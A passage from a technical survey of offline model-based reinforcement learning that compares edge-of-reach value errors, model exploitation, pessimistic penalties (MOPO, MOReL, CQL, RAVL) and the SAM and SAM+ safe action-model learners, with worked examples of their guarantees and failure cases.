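The perfect model ruined performance on all three walker datasets and two of the three hopper datasets. On hopper data that included expert behavior, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1. Half-cheetah performance clearly dropped on only one dataset.

Sims and colleagues blame the short length of the simulated trajectories. To keep model errors from building up, most methods of this kind start from a logged state and simulate only a few steps. Some states can then be reached only on the last step, whatever the policy. They call these states edge-of-reach. The learner uses the values of these states as targets when it updates earlier states, but it never simulates an action from them, so it never updates their values.

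The truck domain shows how this can mislead a policy even when every prediction is correct. Suppose the log contains only the first trajectory, and the learner has a perfect model and uses it to generate one-step trajectories from logged states. With the truck at A and the package at B, the policy can drive to C. The log has no state with the truck at C and the package still at B, so generated trajectories can end in that state but never start there. If the Q-function assigns that state a value of 5, driving to C scores 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, far more than the 0.9 for driving to B and loading. The detour actually delays loading by a step and lowers the return to 0.81. A penalty on model error doesn't prevent this, because the model makes no errors.

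The error also spreads to earlier states. An error of ε at the end of a k-step trajectory contributes γ^(k−t) · ε to the value at step t. With five steps and γ = 0.99, 96 percent of the error reaches the state after the first step. The policy then prefers the states with the most inflated values, which leads it to more edge-of-reach states.

Sims and colleagues isolated the effect in a simple environment, where a point moves around a plane and the learner has the true dynamics. Full episodes last 30 steps, but the learner saw only 10 steps at a time. Its performance improved at first and then collapsed, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, 0.4 percent of the states visited in training, the policy learned the task.

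They also checked whether false predictions could explain the inflated values in the benchmark tasks. Without a penalty, Q-values rose above 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that high would require a reward of about 100 million on every step. The average rewards in the learned model were between 2.4 and 4.9 on the three datasets they examined, and no higher than with the true dynamics. Rewards of this size add up to a few hundred at most, so model exploitation can't have caused the explosion in Q-values. It could still cause smaller overestimates, which an explosion would hide.

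RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on the dynamics model and trains an ensemble of Q-functions, usually ten. Every target uses the lowest of their estimates,

r + γ · min Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

where the minimum is over the ensemble. The Q-functions tend to agree on states whose values they have learned and to disagree on edge-of-reach states, so the minimum mostly lowers the values of the latter. An additional term in training keeps the Q-functions from becoming too similar. With a learned model, RAVL roughly matched the best penalty methods, and with the true dynamics it kept working.

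Sims and colleagues suggest that penalties on the dynamics model work by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. MOPO's penalty correlated positively, but only moderately, with the disagreement among RAVL's Q-functions on all three datasets they checked (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27). The experiment with the true dynamics is stronger evidence because it eliminates model error.

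It is weaker evidence about MOReL. Kidambi and colleagues simulated trajectories of 400 or 500 steps, so few states were out of reach, and an estimate of the final state's value would have mattered little. With γ = 0.99, such an estimate is weighted at 95 percent after five steps but less than 2 percent after 400. Yet their learned model overstated the hopper's return when they blocked nothing, which looks like real model exploitation.

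Changing the length of imagined trajectories can therefore replace one failure with the other. According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), short trajectories make the learner rely on many biased value estimates, whose errors accumulate from one update to the next, while long ones let errors in the dynamics model accumulate. Ni and colleagues chose long trajectories to avoid the accumulation of value errors.

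### Planners and value functions

A planner that searches forward for a complete plan has no edge-of-reach problem. It simulates every step in the model and checks the goal at the end, so it doesn't rely on a learned estimate of the value of an unfinished plan. In the example above, it would continue past the state with the truck at C until it had loaded the package, and find that the detour takes three steps instead of two.

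Most planners use estimates, called heuristics, to decide which states to explore first. A bad heuristic can slow the search or lead to a longer plan, but it can't make an invalid plan pass the final check. A planner would be vulnerable to bad estimates if it stopped after a fixed number of steps and used a learned value to score the state it had reached. Forward search to the goal therefore benefits from a perfect model, whereas the penalty methods in the experiment by Sims and colleagues mostly got worse when given one.

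CQL has value errors for a different reason. It trains only on logged transitions, so only the next action can be unfamiliar during training. In a model-based method, the current policy generates the imagined data, so the learner sees the outcomes of its own actions, but short trajectories leave some states with no outcomes to learn from. Sims and colleagues describe both problems as failures of one condition. Q-learning is reliable only if there is training data for every state-action pair whose value appears in a target, unless the episode ends there. The missing part of the pair is usually the action in CQL's log and the state in short imagined trajectories.

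On this account, MOPO with short trajectories has more in common with CQL than with SAM. A better dynamics model would remove the need for SAM's restrictions, but the danger of untrained value estimates would remain even with a perfect model or a large, accurate log of mediocre behavior.

### A robot that exploited its model

The models in the main D4RL tasks are very accurate, and Sims and colleagues say this is why edge-of-reach states matter more there than model errors. They expect both problems to occur in other tasks. Their tests on tasks with camera images support this, since RAVL performed better when they kept the penalty on the dynamics model.

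Model exploitation was easier to see in an experiment with the four-legged robot ANYmal D. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a neural network on data from an expert policy that made the robot walk at a requested velocity. Five versions of the network's final layers predicted the next observation, and the variance of their predictions served as u in a version of MOPO, which trained a policy on 100-step trajectories simulated by the network. The variance rose with the prediction error as the trajectories grew longer, so it was a reasonable signal of where the model was failing.

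With λ at 0.5 or lower, the policy earned high rewards in imagination but performed badly under the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or higher, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. At λ = 1, it learned to walk, and its performance in imagination predicted its real performance well.

In the D4RL experiments of Sims and colleagues, imagined rewards matched the true ones while the values exploded. On the ANYmal, however, the weakly penalized policies collected high rewards in the model that the real robot did not get. Untrained values could have led the policy to bad behavior, but they could not have made the model reward that behavior. The gap between imagined and real rewards must come from the model's false predictions, which is the failure that MOPO's theory describes.

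Comparisons on three simulated tasks suggest the same thing. When a robot arm had to reach a target, methods without a penalty could still do well if the data covered the task. With a walking humanoid and the ANYmal, the unpenalized methods led to falls and collisions, while the penalized method was consistently better. These robots' movements are harder to predict, so the model probably had more errors that the policy could exploit.

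A penalty on model uncertainty can therefore prevent either failure, depending on the task, and a better benchmark score alone doesn't show which one it prevented. SAM has the narrower and clearer role of preventing false predictions within its class of models. Because it uses complete plans, it avoids the problem of untrained values.

### Pessimism with the wrong rewards

Caution can also help for a reason unrelated to overestimation. Li, Krause and Hutter also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the real ANYmal and deployed it on the robot. The data came from an expert policy and included no falls or collisions, so a policy that stayed close to the data would usually act sensibly. Training on this data alone was not fully stable, partly because it lacked direct measurements of contact with the ground. Adding simulated data helped.

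In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied this effect by training policies with deliberately wrong rewards. They set the logged rewards to zero, replaced them with random numbers between 0 and 1, or reversed their signs. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five algorithms, including CQL. On several datasets for the simulated hopper, policies trained on these rewards moved forward well and stayed upright longer than a policy that copied the log. Some outperformed policies trained on the correct rewards.

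Their explanation is that a pessimistic learner has an incentive to stay where it has data, whatever the rewards are. They prove that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms approximately solve the constrained problem of maximizing the given reward while staying within the data's support over the long run. The proof uses the fact that these algorithms perform well under every reward function that agrees with the log, including one with a large penalty outside the data. The proof covers theoretical versions of MOPO and MOReL.

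Staying within the data leads to good behavior only if the data are suitably biased. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a policy that avoids running out of data must avoid falling, and the longest episodes usually have the highest returns. In half-cheetah, where all episodes last 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm on datasets that mixed many behavior policies, because a policy can stay within such data in many ways, including bad ones.

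CQL benefited much less than the provably pessimistic algorithms. With wrong rewards on the walker, it almost completely failed except on expert data, even where episode length was a good guide to quality. Lower values for unusual actions apparently don't always create a strong incentive to stay in familiar states.

This makes benchmark results harder to interpret. When every training reward is zero, an optimizer has no falsely promising reward to exploit, yet a cautious method can still score well. Li, Misra and colleagues therefore recommend also training on wrong rewards when comparing algorithms, to separate the effect of maximizing reward from the effect of staying near the data.

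A simple example of this tendency is a grid that contains some lava and a key, which is the goal. Logged trajectories that touch the lava stop soon afterwards, while a trajectory that reaches the key can remain there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner reaches the key with any of three wrong rewards, because the lava leads to a region without data.

SAM has a much weaker tendency of this kind. If the log contains a step onto the lava, SAM treats that step as applicable and predicts its result correctly. No logged action starts from the lava, so a plan cannot continue from there, but it can end there if the goal is to reach that square. SAM guarantees that a plan reaches the specified goal, even if that goal is the wrong one.

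## When actions have random effects

SAM can guarantee that a plan reaches its goal because each action does the same thing every time. Suppose that picking up a package closes the truck's door one time in ten. If the log contains ten pickups that began with the door open, there is a 35 percent chance that the door stayed open every time. SAM would then delete "door closed" from the preconditions, record no effect on the door, and predict that future pickups will always leave it open.

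Stern and Juba left random outcomes to future work in 2017. In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) extend SAM to cover them, with an algorithm called SAM+. They explain that random effects invalidate only one of SAM's three rules, the rule that a fact absent after an action is not one of its effects. An effect that occurs only sometimes may be absent after any given use of the action. SAM never applies this rule when it builds a model, but its safety proof relies on it to exclude unexpected effects. Juba and Stern conclude that no learner can achieve the strict form of safety in a random domain.

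The other two rules still hold. Random outcomes don't change what must be true before an action, so SAM+ learns preconditions exactly as SAM does, and any action its model allows is certain to be applicable. A fact that appears after an action must still be an effect of that action, since nothing else changes the state, but the learner now has to estimate how often the effect will occur. The log may also include trajectories that miss their goal, because a good policy can fail by chance.

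### Intervals for the effects

Take one action and one fact. Let n be the number of logged uses of the action that began with the fact false, and k the number of those that ended with it true. Uses that began with the fact already true reveal nothing about whether the action would have made it true. SAM+ computes an interval for the probability of the effect from these two counts:

| What happened in the n uses | Interval for the probability |
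|---|---|
| The fact became true in some of them | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) |
| It never became true | 0 to ln(1/δ)/n |
| It became true every time | 1 − ln(1/δ)/n to 1 |

Each interval misses the real probability with a chance of at most δ. SAM+ treats effects that make a fact false in the same way. (The printed condition for the last row refers to uses that began with the fact true, but the proof needs uses that began with it false.)

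If an action succeeded in 160 of 200 trials and δ is 0.01, the first formula gives 0.80 ± 0.115. An effect that never occurred in 200 trials has a probability of at most 0.023, and one that occurred every time has a probability of at least 0.977. The 0.023 limit follows because, if the real probability were ε or more, the chance of 200 misses in a row would be at most (1 − ε)²⁰⁰, which falls to 0.01 when ε is about 0.023. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the margin for an effect that sometimes occurs shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With a hundred times as much data, the bound would fall from 0.023 to 0.00023, and the margin from 0.115 to 0.0115.

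When n is 0, the interval runs from 0 to 1. This does no harm, because SAM+ then makes the fact a precondition, as SAM does.

A model contains many intervals, and a planner relies on all of them. With |F| facts and |A| actions, there are 2|F||A| possible effects, so Juba and Stern divide the permitted error δ by that number. For 7 facts and 12 actions, dividing δ by 168 raises the two figures for 200 trials from 0.115 to 0.161 and from 0.023 to 0.049.

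In *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (2022), Juba and Stern apply SAM+ to a robot that must fetch coffee on a rainy day without getting wet. Leaving the office without an umbrella soaks the robot with probability 0.9, and so does walking back without one. Their log has four kinds of trajectory. In the first, the robot gets wet on the way out; in the second, it gets wet on the way back; and in the third, it stays dry both ways without an umbrella. In the fourth, it takes an umbrella.

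With one trajectory of each kind and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of getting wet on the way out is 1/3 ± 0.71, a range that includes every possible probability. With 100 of each kind, it is 1/3 ± 0.07, which excludes the true value of 0.9. The formula assumes that the outcomes in the log are a random sample, but a log with equal numbers of lucky and unlucky trips is far from random. Juba and Stern note that equal numbers may be unrealistic and try a likelier mixture of 895 trajectories of the first kind, 95 of the second and 10 of the third, which gives an estimate of 0.895. Removing duplicates from a log or keeping only the successes could invalidate the guarantee in the same way, whereas deterministic SAM would remain safe on whatever trajectories were left.

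### Planning for the worst values in the intervals

A solution in a random domain is a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions, since the next action may depend on how the last one turned out. Each choice of values from the intervals gives one possible version of the domain. The planner looks for the policy whose lowest success probability across these versions is highest. Juba and Stern call this the maximin success probability.

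Suppose a goal requires two actions to succeed, each with a success probability of 0.80 ± 0.115. The estimated chance of reaching the goal is 0.8² = 0.64, but the guaranteed chance is 0.685² = 0.47. With five such actions, the estimate is 0.33 and the guarantee is 0.15. If a failed attempt changes nothing and the policy can try again, two attempts at each action raise the guarantee in the two-action case to 0.81, ignoring any side effects that don't appear in the log.

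The worst case also changes which action the planner prefers. An action that succeeded in all five of its trials has a guaranteed success probability of only 0.08, compared with 0.685 for one that succeeded in 160 of 200, so the planner prefers the second. The first would need 15 successes in a row to overtake it. A planner that trusted the observed rates would choose the barely tested action, another instance of the optimizer's curse.

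Juba and Stern's safety theorem has two parts. First, every action that the learned model allows is certain to be applicable in the real domain. Second, with probability at least 1 − δ, all 168 intervals contain the real probabilities, in which case every policy's real chance of success is at least its worst-case value. This second guarantee covers all policies at once, so it holds however many the planner compares.

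Finding the exact worst case can be hard, so Juba and Stern also use a simpler lower bound. For each trajectory that reaches the goal, they multiply the lowest probabilities of its steps, then add the products. In the coffee example, suppose the log contains the 1,000 trajectories without an umbrella from the more likely mixture, plus 1,000 with one. Taking the umbrella always works in reality. The route has five steps, and at each step five facts must either change or stay as predicted. This gives 25 factors of about 0.993, so the guaranteed chance of success is about 0.85.

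Without an umbrella, the real chance of staying dry both ways is 0.01, but the guaranteed chance is 0 because the interval for the probability of getting wet on the way back reaches 1. A wet robot also can't act in the learned model. No logged action began with the robot wet, so "dry" remains a precondition of every action, although no action requires it in the real domain. The wet states work much like MOReL's HALT state, but SAM+ gets this effect from the log, without an added penalty.

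### The number of trajectories

The completeness theorem compares the learned model with the policies that produced the log. Suppose those policies solve a random problem with probability p and take L steps on average. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average maximin success probability in the learned model is at least p − ε, provided that the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 4096 · |A|²|F|³L² / ((1−ε)⁴ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ)

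The success rate p averages over both the random draw of problems and the random outcomes of actions. If half the problems are unsolvable and the logged policies solve the rest 80 percent of the time, p is 0.4. As with SAM, new problems must come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

For a domain the size of the truck example, with 12 actions, 7 facts and 4 steps, setting ε = δ = 0.1 gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ trajectories. A system that logged one per second would need 13 million years to collect them. Stern and Juba's formula for deterministic actions gives about 2,500 for the same number of facts and actions.

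The formula is the product of three factors, each from a requirement in the proof. First, the learner may ignore actions that appear in fewer than about ε/|A| of the trajectories but must learn all the others, so it needs on the order of |A|/ε trajectories for each use of the rarest action it must learn. Second, the fact in question may already be true in almost all of those uses, and the learner learns nothing from such uses, so the proof needs another factor of about |A||F|/ε. Third, the probability estimates must be precise. At each of L steps, each of |F| facts can reduce the guaranteed success probability by the width of its interval, so the widths must be on the order of ε/(|F|L). Since the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, this adds a factor of |F|²L²/ε². The product is |A|²|F|³L²/ε⁴.

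In the example, the intervals must be no wider than 0.0014, which takes 7.8 million observations of an action taken when a given fact is false. The total is about 50 million times larger, to allow for rare actions and conditions. Doubling ε to 0.2 cuts the total by a factor of ten, whereas lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises it by only 57 percent.

A real log would probably need far fewer trajectories. The proof treats every fact as if it changed at random, but in the coffee domain only getting wet is random. For an effect that always or never occurs, about 5,100 observations give the same width as 7.8 million do for a random one. The proof also assumes that the rarest actions and conditions are as rare as they can be while still mattering. Juba and Stern give no experiments showing how loose the bound is in practice. Still, even 7.8 million observations are more than one could collect from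 most physical systems, and the requirement behind that number is modest, since it allows a loss of up to 0.1 in success probability over four steps.

### Midpoints and a minimum count

Most planners for random domains require a single probability for each effect, so Juba and Stern also describe a version of SAM+ without intervals. It uses the observed rate k/n for effects that sometimes occurred. For effects that never or always occurred, it uses the midpoint of the interval, so an effect that never occurred in n uses gets a small positive probability.

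A midpoint is a poor estimate when the interval is wide, so this version adds preconditions. If a fact was false at the start of too few logged uses of an action, the fact becomes a precondition, and the action is forbidden wherever the fact is false. In SAM, "too few" means none, but here the threshold depends on the longest plan the user wants to allow. For plans of up to four steps in the example above, the threshold is 7.8 million uses if the fact became true after some uses but not others, and 5,100 if it became true after all or none of them.

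The midpoints weaken the safety guarantee, because a model built on them can overstate a plan's chance of success. Juba and Stern's claim that the predicted success probability is at most 1 + ε times the real one cannot hold for every goal. In the coffee example, this version gives the robot a 1 percent chance of acquiring coffee merely by leaving the office, because the 300 departures in the log can't rule it out. The real chance is 0, so the prediction is higher than any multiple of it. For plans within the permitted length, the widths of the intervals do guarantee that the prediction is too high by at most ε(1−ε)²/4, or about 0.02 when ε is 0.1.

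Their completeness theorem for this version requires only that the difference be bounded. It guarantees a success probability of at least p − 3ε for policies of up to L/ε steps. If the logged policies succeed 80 percent of the time and ε is 0.1, the learned policy succeeds at least 50 percent of the time. The theorem states that the same number of trajectories is needed as before. But the thresholds rise with the square of the permitted length, so the number needed is probably larger by a factor on the order of 1/ε².

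This count threshold serves the same purpose as MOReL's unknown state-action detector. SAM+ allows an action only in states where each of the |F| estimated probabilities is within half an interval's width of its true value. The distance between the predicted and real distributions over next states is at most the sum of these errors, which in the example is 7 × 0.0007, or about 0.005. The allowed pairs are therefore known in the sense of Kidambi and colleagues, with α = 0.005, unless the log was one of the unlucky ones. MOReL's theory assumes this guarantee, but it can be proved for SAM+ because SAM+ assumes that the domain has a simple structure.

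### Effects that occur together

SAM+ assumes that an action's effects occur independently of one another and that their probabilities don't depend on the rest of the state. In a domain with 7 facts and 12 actions, these assumptions reduce the number of values a learner has to estimate from 195,072 to 168. The larger number comes from estimating a distribution over 128 next states for each action in each of 128 states.

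Many ordinary actions violate the assumption that effects occur independently. If a drive from A to B fails one time in five, the truck ends up either at B or still at A. SAM+ learns "at B" and "not at A" as separate effects, each with a probability of 80 percent. In its model, the truck has a 16 percent chance of being in both places and a 16 percent chance of being in neither. In this case the error makes the planner too cautious, because the chance of a proper arrival is 64 percent in the model instead of 80 percent.

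In other cases the error makes the safety guarantee false. For example, a vending machine might take a customer's only coin and dispense either coffee or tea with equal probability. If each drink appeared 100 times in 200 logged uses by empty-handed customers, then with δ = 0.01 for each interval, SAM+ guarantees each drink a probability of at least 0.385. It therefore guarantees a 15 percent chance of getting both, when the real chance is 0. More data would only raise the false guarantee toward 25 percent.

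For small groups of dependent facts, Juba and Stern suggest treating each group as one variable with several values. The truck's position would then be a single variable with the values A, B and C, so a drive could not leave the truck in two places. However, the designer has to know which facts belong together, and one action may change many of them at once.

An older representation handles this directly. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling described an action by a list of possible outcomes, each a set of effects that occur together, so the vending machine would have two outcomes. They learned these descriptions with a greedy search. Juba and Stern point out that this line of work offers no theoretical guarantees.

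In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) give guarantees for such actions. Their algorithm learns actions that have a small number of possible outcomes, each of which may set any number of facts. Many benchmark domains fit this description. In a 2023 version, they claimed that the benchmark domains of stochastic planning fit it, without the qualifier "many". The algorithm needs polynomial time and a polynomial number of trajectories, as long as the number of outcomes per action is bounded by a constant.

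That condition excludes some actions that SAM+ handles easily. Ten effects that each occur independently or not at all have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, each of which counts as a separate outcome. SAM+ needs only ten intervals for them. But an action that either changes ten facts together or does nothing has just two outcomes, and SAM+ would model it incorrectly. A model that combined several independent groups of outcomes would cover both actions. In 2022 Juba and Stern left open the question of whether a learner could handle such models efficiently.

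Learning an action's possible outcomes is harder than tabulating the observed changes, because an effect that makes a fact true can't be seen when the fact was already true. Suppose that every logged customer of the vending machine already held either coffee or tea, and got the other drink half the time. The machine might dispense one of the two drinks at random, or it might dispense both half the time and nothing otherwise. Either machine would produce the same log, but an empty-handed customer would always get exactly one drink from the first and either both or neither from the second.

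SAM+ would let an empty-handed customer use the machine, because each drink was missing before at least one logged use. Deng and Juba's guarantee permits an action only in states where the learned dynamics are accurate. Any learner that meets this guarantee must forbid the use, since the log fits two machines that respond differently to an empty-handed customer. As with the flu medicine, the learner can't decide whether to permit an action by checking a state's facts one at a time.

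Deng and Juba also prove approximate completeness. If the logged trajectories achieve goals from some distribution, then with high probability the learned model contains plans that achieve goals from the same distribution. They permit actions only where the model is accurate, and MOReL defines a known state-action pair in nearly the same words.

### What still separates the two approaches

With random effects, the symbolic approach becomes a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning in most respects. SAM+ solves a worst-case problem over an uncertainty set, the same problem Ni and colleagues use to describe the reinforcement learning methods. The set now contains the real domain only with high probability, and a policy that the planner accepts may fail even when every interval contains the true probability. The completeness theorem guarantees performance close to that of the policies that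 generated the log, as MOReL's theory does. Replacing an estimate of 0.80 with 0.685 amounts to a deduction for uncertainty, much like the penalties in reinforcement learning, though Juba and Stern consider those penalties a poor match for goals.

However, the deduction is better targeted than MOPO's. When the worst case is computed exactly, uncertainty about a fact lowers a policy's value only if the goal or a later action depends on that fact, whereas MOPO penalizes any error in the predicted next state. The deduction also shrinks as data accumulate, unlike CQL's penalty at a given α. Ten thousand uses of an action give an interval about 30 times narrower than ten uses do, even if they make up a tiny share of the log.

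Even when effects are random, a conservative symbolic model can still prove that an action is applicable, which pessimistic offline reinforcement learning does not do. This proof is useful for a robot that must never attempt an impossible action but can tolerate an unlucky result. It is of little use where every action is always possible and the danger lies in the result, as with the simulated walkers, whose motors accept any command.

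The two approaches differ more in how they describe the world. A domain with 30 facts has about a billion states, but SAM+ needs only 60 pairs of counts for each action, because a count from one state applies to every other state in which the same fact is false. SAM+ can therefore compute valid intervals, while MOReL and MOPO rely on ensembles instead. The intervals are valid only if the assumption behind them holds, as the vending machine example showed, and someone must choose the facts in advance. Juba and Stern left continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, as an open problem.

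## What each guarantee promises and what it assumes

SAM, SAM+, MOReL, MOPO and CQL all come with proofs, but their guarantees differ. Some hold for every plan or policy, including whichever one the search picks, while others hold only for the policy that training returns. Some also have a small probability δ of failing because the log is an unlucky sample.

| Method | Promise | Holds for | Probability | Main assumptions |
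|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | The plan reaches the goal | Every plan found with the model | Certain | Deterministic effects, preconditions that must all hold, complete and error-free log |
| SAM+ | Every action is applicable | Every policy | Certain | As for SAM, except that effects may be random |
| SAM+ | The chance of success is at least the worst-case value | Every policy | 1 − δ | Also, effects are independent |
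| MOReL | The real return is at least the pessimistic return minus S + A | Every policy | Certain | Model error is at most α on all known pairs |
| MOReL | The return is at least about that of the behavior policy | Output policy | 1 − Cδ, for a constant C | Finitely many states and actions, very large log |
| MOPO | The real return is at least the penalized return | Every policy | Certain | The penalty covers the model error everywhere |
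| CQL | The estimated value is at most the real value | The evaluated policy, at every logged state | 1 − δ | α is large enough, separate value for each state and action |
| CQL | The return is at least that of the behavior policy minus ζ | Output policy | 1 − δ | Exact optimization, separate value for each state and action |

SAM's soundness guarantee holds for any log, so it needs no failure probability. For SAM+ and CQL, δ limits how often a log leads to false guarantees, not how often an individual run fails. With δ = 0.05, up to one log in twenty may lead to false guarantees, perhaps about many policies at once, and a user can't tell from the log whether this has happened.

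The theorems for MOReL and MOPO are certain only because they assume a bound on model error. Where outcomes are random, a finite log can establish that bound with high probability at best, so there is still a risk that the log is misleading and the bound is wrong.

A guarantee of matching the behavior policy is also weak when that policy is poor. If the logged drivers crash on one trip in ten, a learned policy that crashes equally often satisfies the guarantee. MOPO's penalized return is an absolute figure, so a user can estimate it in the learned model and reject a poor policy before deployment. MOPO's optimizer always returns some policy, whereas a planner using SAM's model returns nothing when it finds no plan.

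### What an average return leaves open

A return bound applies to the average over many runs, so individual runs can still fail. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, which puts returns between −100 and 100. A policy with a guaranteed return of 80 might earn 80 every time, or it might earn 100 in nine runs out of ten and −100 in the tenth, which also averages 80. The bound limits how common failures are, since at most a fifth of the runs can have a return of 0 or less.

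The average usually covers different starting states too. A treatment policy could satisfy a bound on average return while failing every patient of a type that makes up a tenth of cases. CQL's lower bound applies to each logged state separately, so high values in some states can't offset a low true value in another. But the value it bounds is still an average over everything that might happen after that state.

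With deterministic actions and a known initial state, a plan has only one possible run, so SAM's guarantee for the plan also covers that run. SAM's model also predicts every intermediate state correctly, so a user can check in advance whether the plan passes through a state they want to avoid. SAM+ guarantees less. With a guaranteed success probability of 0.85, a plan can fail in 15 of 100 runs, though never because an action is inapplicable.

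### How small errors add up

The return bounds also weaken quickly as the horizon grows. MOReL's theorem allows the pessimistic process to overvalue a policy by as much as 2γRα/(1−γ)² because of model error, even if the learner knows the initial states exactly. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.01, this term is 198. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so a policy that scores 100 in the pessimistic process is guaranteed a real return of only −98.

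| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Error term with α = 0.01 | α that keeps the term to a tenth of the highest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 0.00005 |

For γ = 0.99, keeping the term at or below 10 requires the model's predicted probability of any event to be within about 0.0005 of the true probability at every known state-action pair. The comparison with the optimal policy includes the term twice, so keeping the total at or below 10 requires predictions within about 0.00025.

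Part of the 198 comes from a loose step in the proof. Two runs that stay together with probability 0.99 at each step are still together after 100 steps with probability 0.37. Adding up the possible losses using these exact probabilities gives 99.5 instead of 198. That is still close to the highest return, and the two calculations nearly agree for small α, so a useful guarantee still needs a very accurate model.

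MOPO's bound has the same weakness. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error estimate u is 0.01 everywhere, λ is 99 and the possible loss 2λε is again 198. In a task that never ends, the penalty lowers every policy's score by the same 99 points, so it doesn't change which one MOPO chooses. The penalty affects that choice only through differences in uncertainty between policies, so MOPO can pick a good policy even when the total uncertainty makes its guarantee worthless.

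The guarantee that MOReL will roughly match the behavior policy requires an enormous log. Kidambi and colleagues require a number of independent trajectories proportional to 1/d², where d is the share of the behavior policy's discounted visits that go to the rarest state-action pair it uses. If d is one in a thousand and δ is 0.05, this comes to about 10 million trajectories, taking the unspecified constant C as 1. Even then, with γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, their formula allows a loss of about 14,000, although two returns can differ by at most 200. The result mainly shows that the loss approaches zero as the log grows without limit.

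CQL's improvement guarantee involves similar numbers. The sampling error in Kumar and colleagues' formula for ζ includes the factor 2γR/(1−γ)², which is 19,800 in the example, divided by the square root of the number of visits to each state. With four actions and a transition-error constant of 1, reducing this part of ζ to 10 takes about 16 million visits per state, even for a policy identical to the behavior policy.

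SAM avoids accumulating error because its α is exactly 0, so every action starts from the predicted state, however long the plan. A finite log can achieve this because the facts are discrete and the actions deterministic, so one triple is enough to eliminate every action model that predicts it wrongly. By contrast, estimating a probability leaves some error however large the log is.

In SAM+, errors add up in proportion to the number of steps, but at worst they reduce the probability of success to zero. MOReL's term grows with the square of the horizon because an early mistake can reduce the reward at every later step. As a fraction of the highest possible return, however, that term also grows only in proportion to the horizon, so SAM+ has no special protection against long horizons.

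### When a proven plan fails

SAM's strong guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the log and the domain. Stern and Juba assume that states are fully observable, and a single unrecorded fact is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

Suppose the road from B to C has a gate that is open by day and closed at night. The log records where the truck and the package are, but not whether the gate is open, and every logged drive took place by day. Because the log includes drives from B to C with the package in different places, SAM learns that this drive requires only that the truck be at B. If a planner uses this model to plan a delivery at night, the soundness proof applies to every step of the plan, but the plan fails because the closed gate stops the truck with the package still on board.

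The user could not have predicted this failure from the log. If the log had recorded the gate's state, "gate open" would have been true before every drive, SAM would have kept it as a precondition, and the planner would not have used that road at night. Leaving out a fact therefore makes SAM less conservative. More daytime trajectories wouldn't help, and neither would nighttime attempts if the log included only successful executions.

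Ordinarily, 300 successes without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that failures occur at most 1 percent of the time. A log that leaves out failures can't support this estimate. If the log includes them, SAM+ can treat the gate's state as random. With the gate closed on 30 percent of trips, it would estimate a success probability of about 0.7 for the drive. But it would also treat a second attempt as independent of the first, and so predict a 91 percent chance of success within two tries. The real figure would remain near 70 percent, because a gate that is closed on the first try is still closed on the second.

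Recording errors create a different danger, because they make SAM less safe as the log grows. Suppose that just before a pickup at B, one reading in a thousand wrongly places the truck somewhere else. The first time this happens, SAM deletes "truck at B" from the pickup's preconditions and never restores it. The probability of at least one such error is 63 percent after 1,000 pickups and more than 99 percent after 5,000.

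Some of these errors leave a contradiction that a user could find, but the unrecorded gate does not. If the log wrongly places the truck at A after a drive from A to B, that entry rules out "truck at B" as an effect of driving there, while the correctly recorded drives show that it must be one. SAM doesn't apply the rule that would reveal this contradiction, but a separate check could.

SAM also assumes that an action's preconditions are a list of facts that must all hold. Suppose a hybrid truck can drive with either fuel or a charged battery, and the log includes one drive without fuel and another without charge. SAM deletes both facts from the preconditions and then allows the truck to drive with neither. This error occurs even though the log is complete and correct, because no action model in SAM's class can describe the truck.

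### How well ensembles measure model error

The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL require an upper bound on model error at every relevant state-action pair, and an ensemble doesn't provide one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prediction intervals with strong guarantees are hard to construct and treat the problem as outside the scope of their paper. They also warn that, without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

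The evidence suggests that the usual measures are better at ranking errors than at bounding them. Some tracked the true error well in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but in tests by Akgül and colleagues, MOPO's penalty covered the error in the value target at most 14 percent of the time.

A penalty that ranks state-action pairs correctly by model error may be enough for choosing a policy. If the penalty is always half the true error, it ranks every pair correctly, and doubling λ turns it into a valid bound. But no value of λ can correct a penalty of zero where the model is badly wrong. A single such pair barely affects the overall correlation with the true error, but an optimizer may steer the policy to it. Testing the model on held-out logged transitions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the log lacks the pairs that matter most.

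In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) argue that ensembles don't necessarily capture the error that matters. Their method, GELATO, penalizes a state-action pair according to its average distance from the five nearest logged pairs. It measures the distance between two pairs by adding up how much the model's prediction changes along a path between them in a learned representation. In a grid world with four rooms, this distance reflected the length of the path around the walls, while straight-line distance in the same representation did not.

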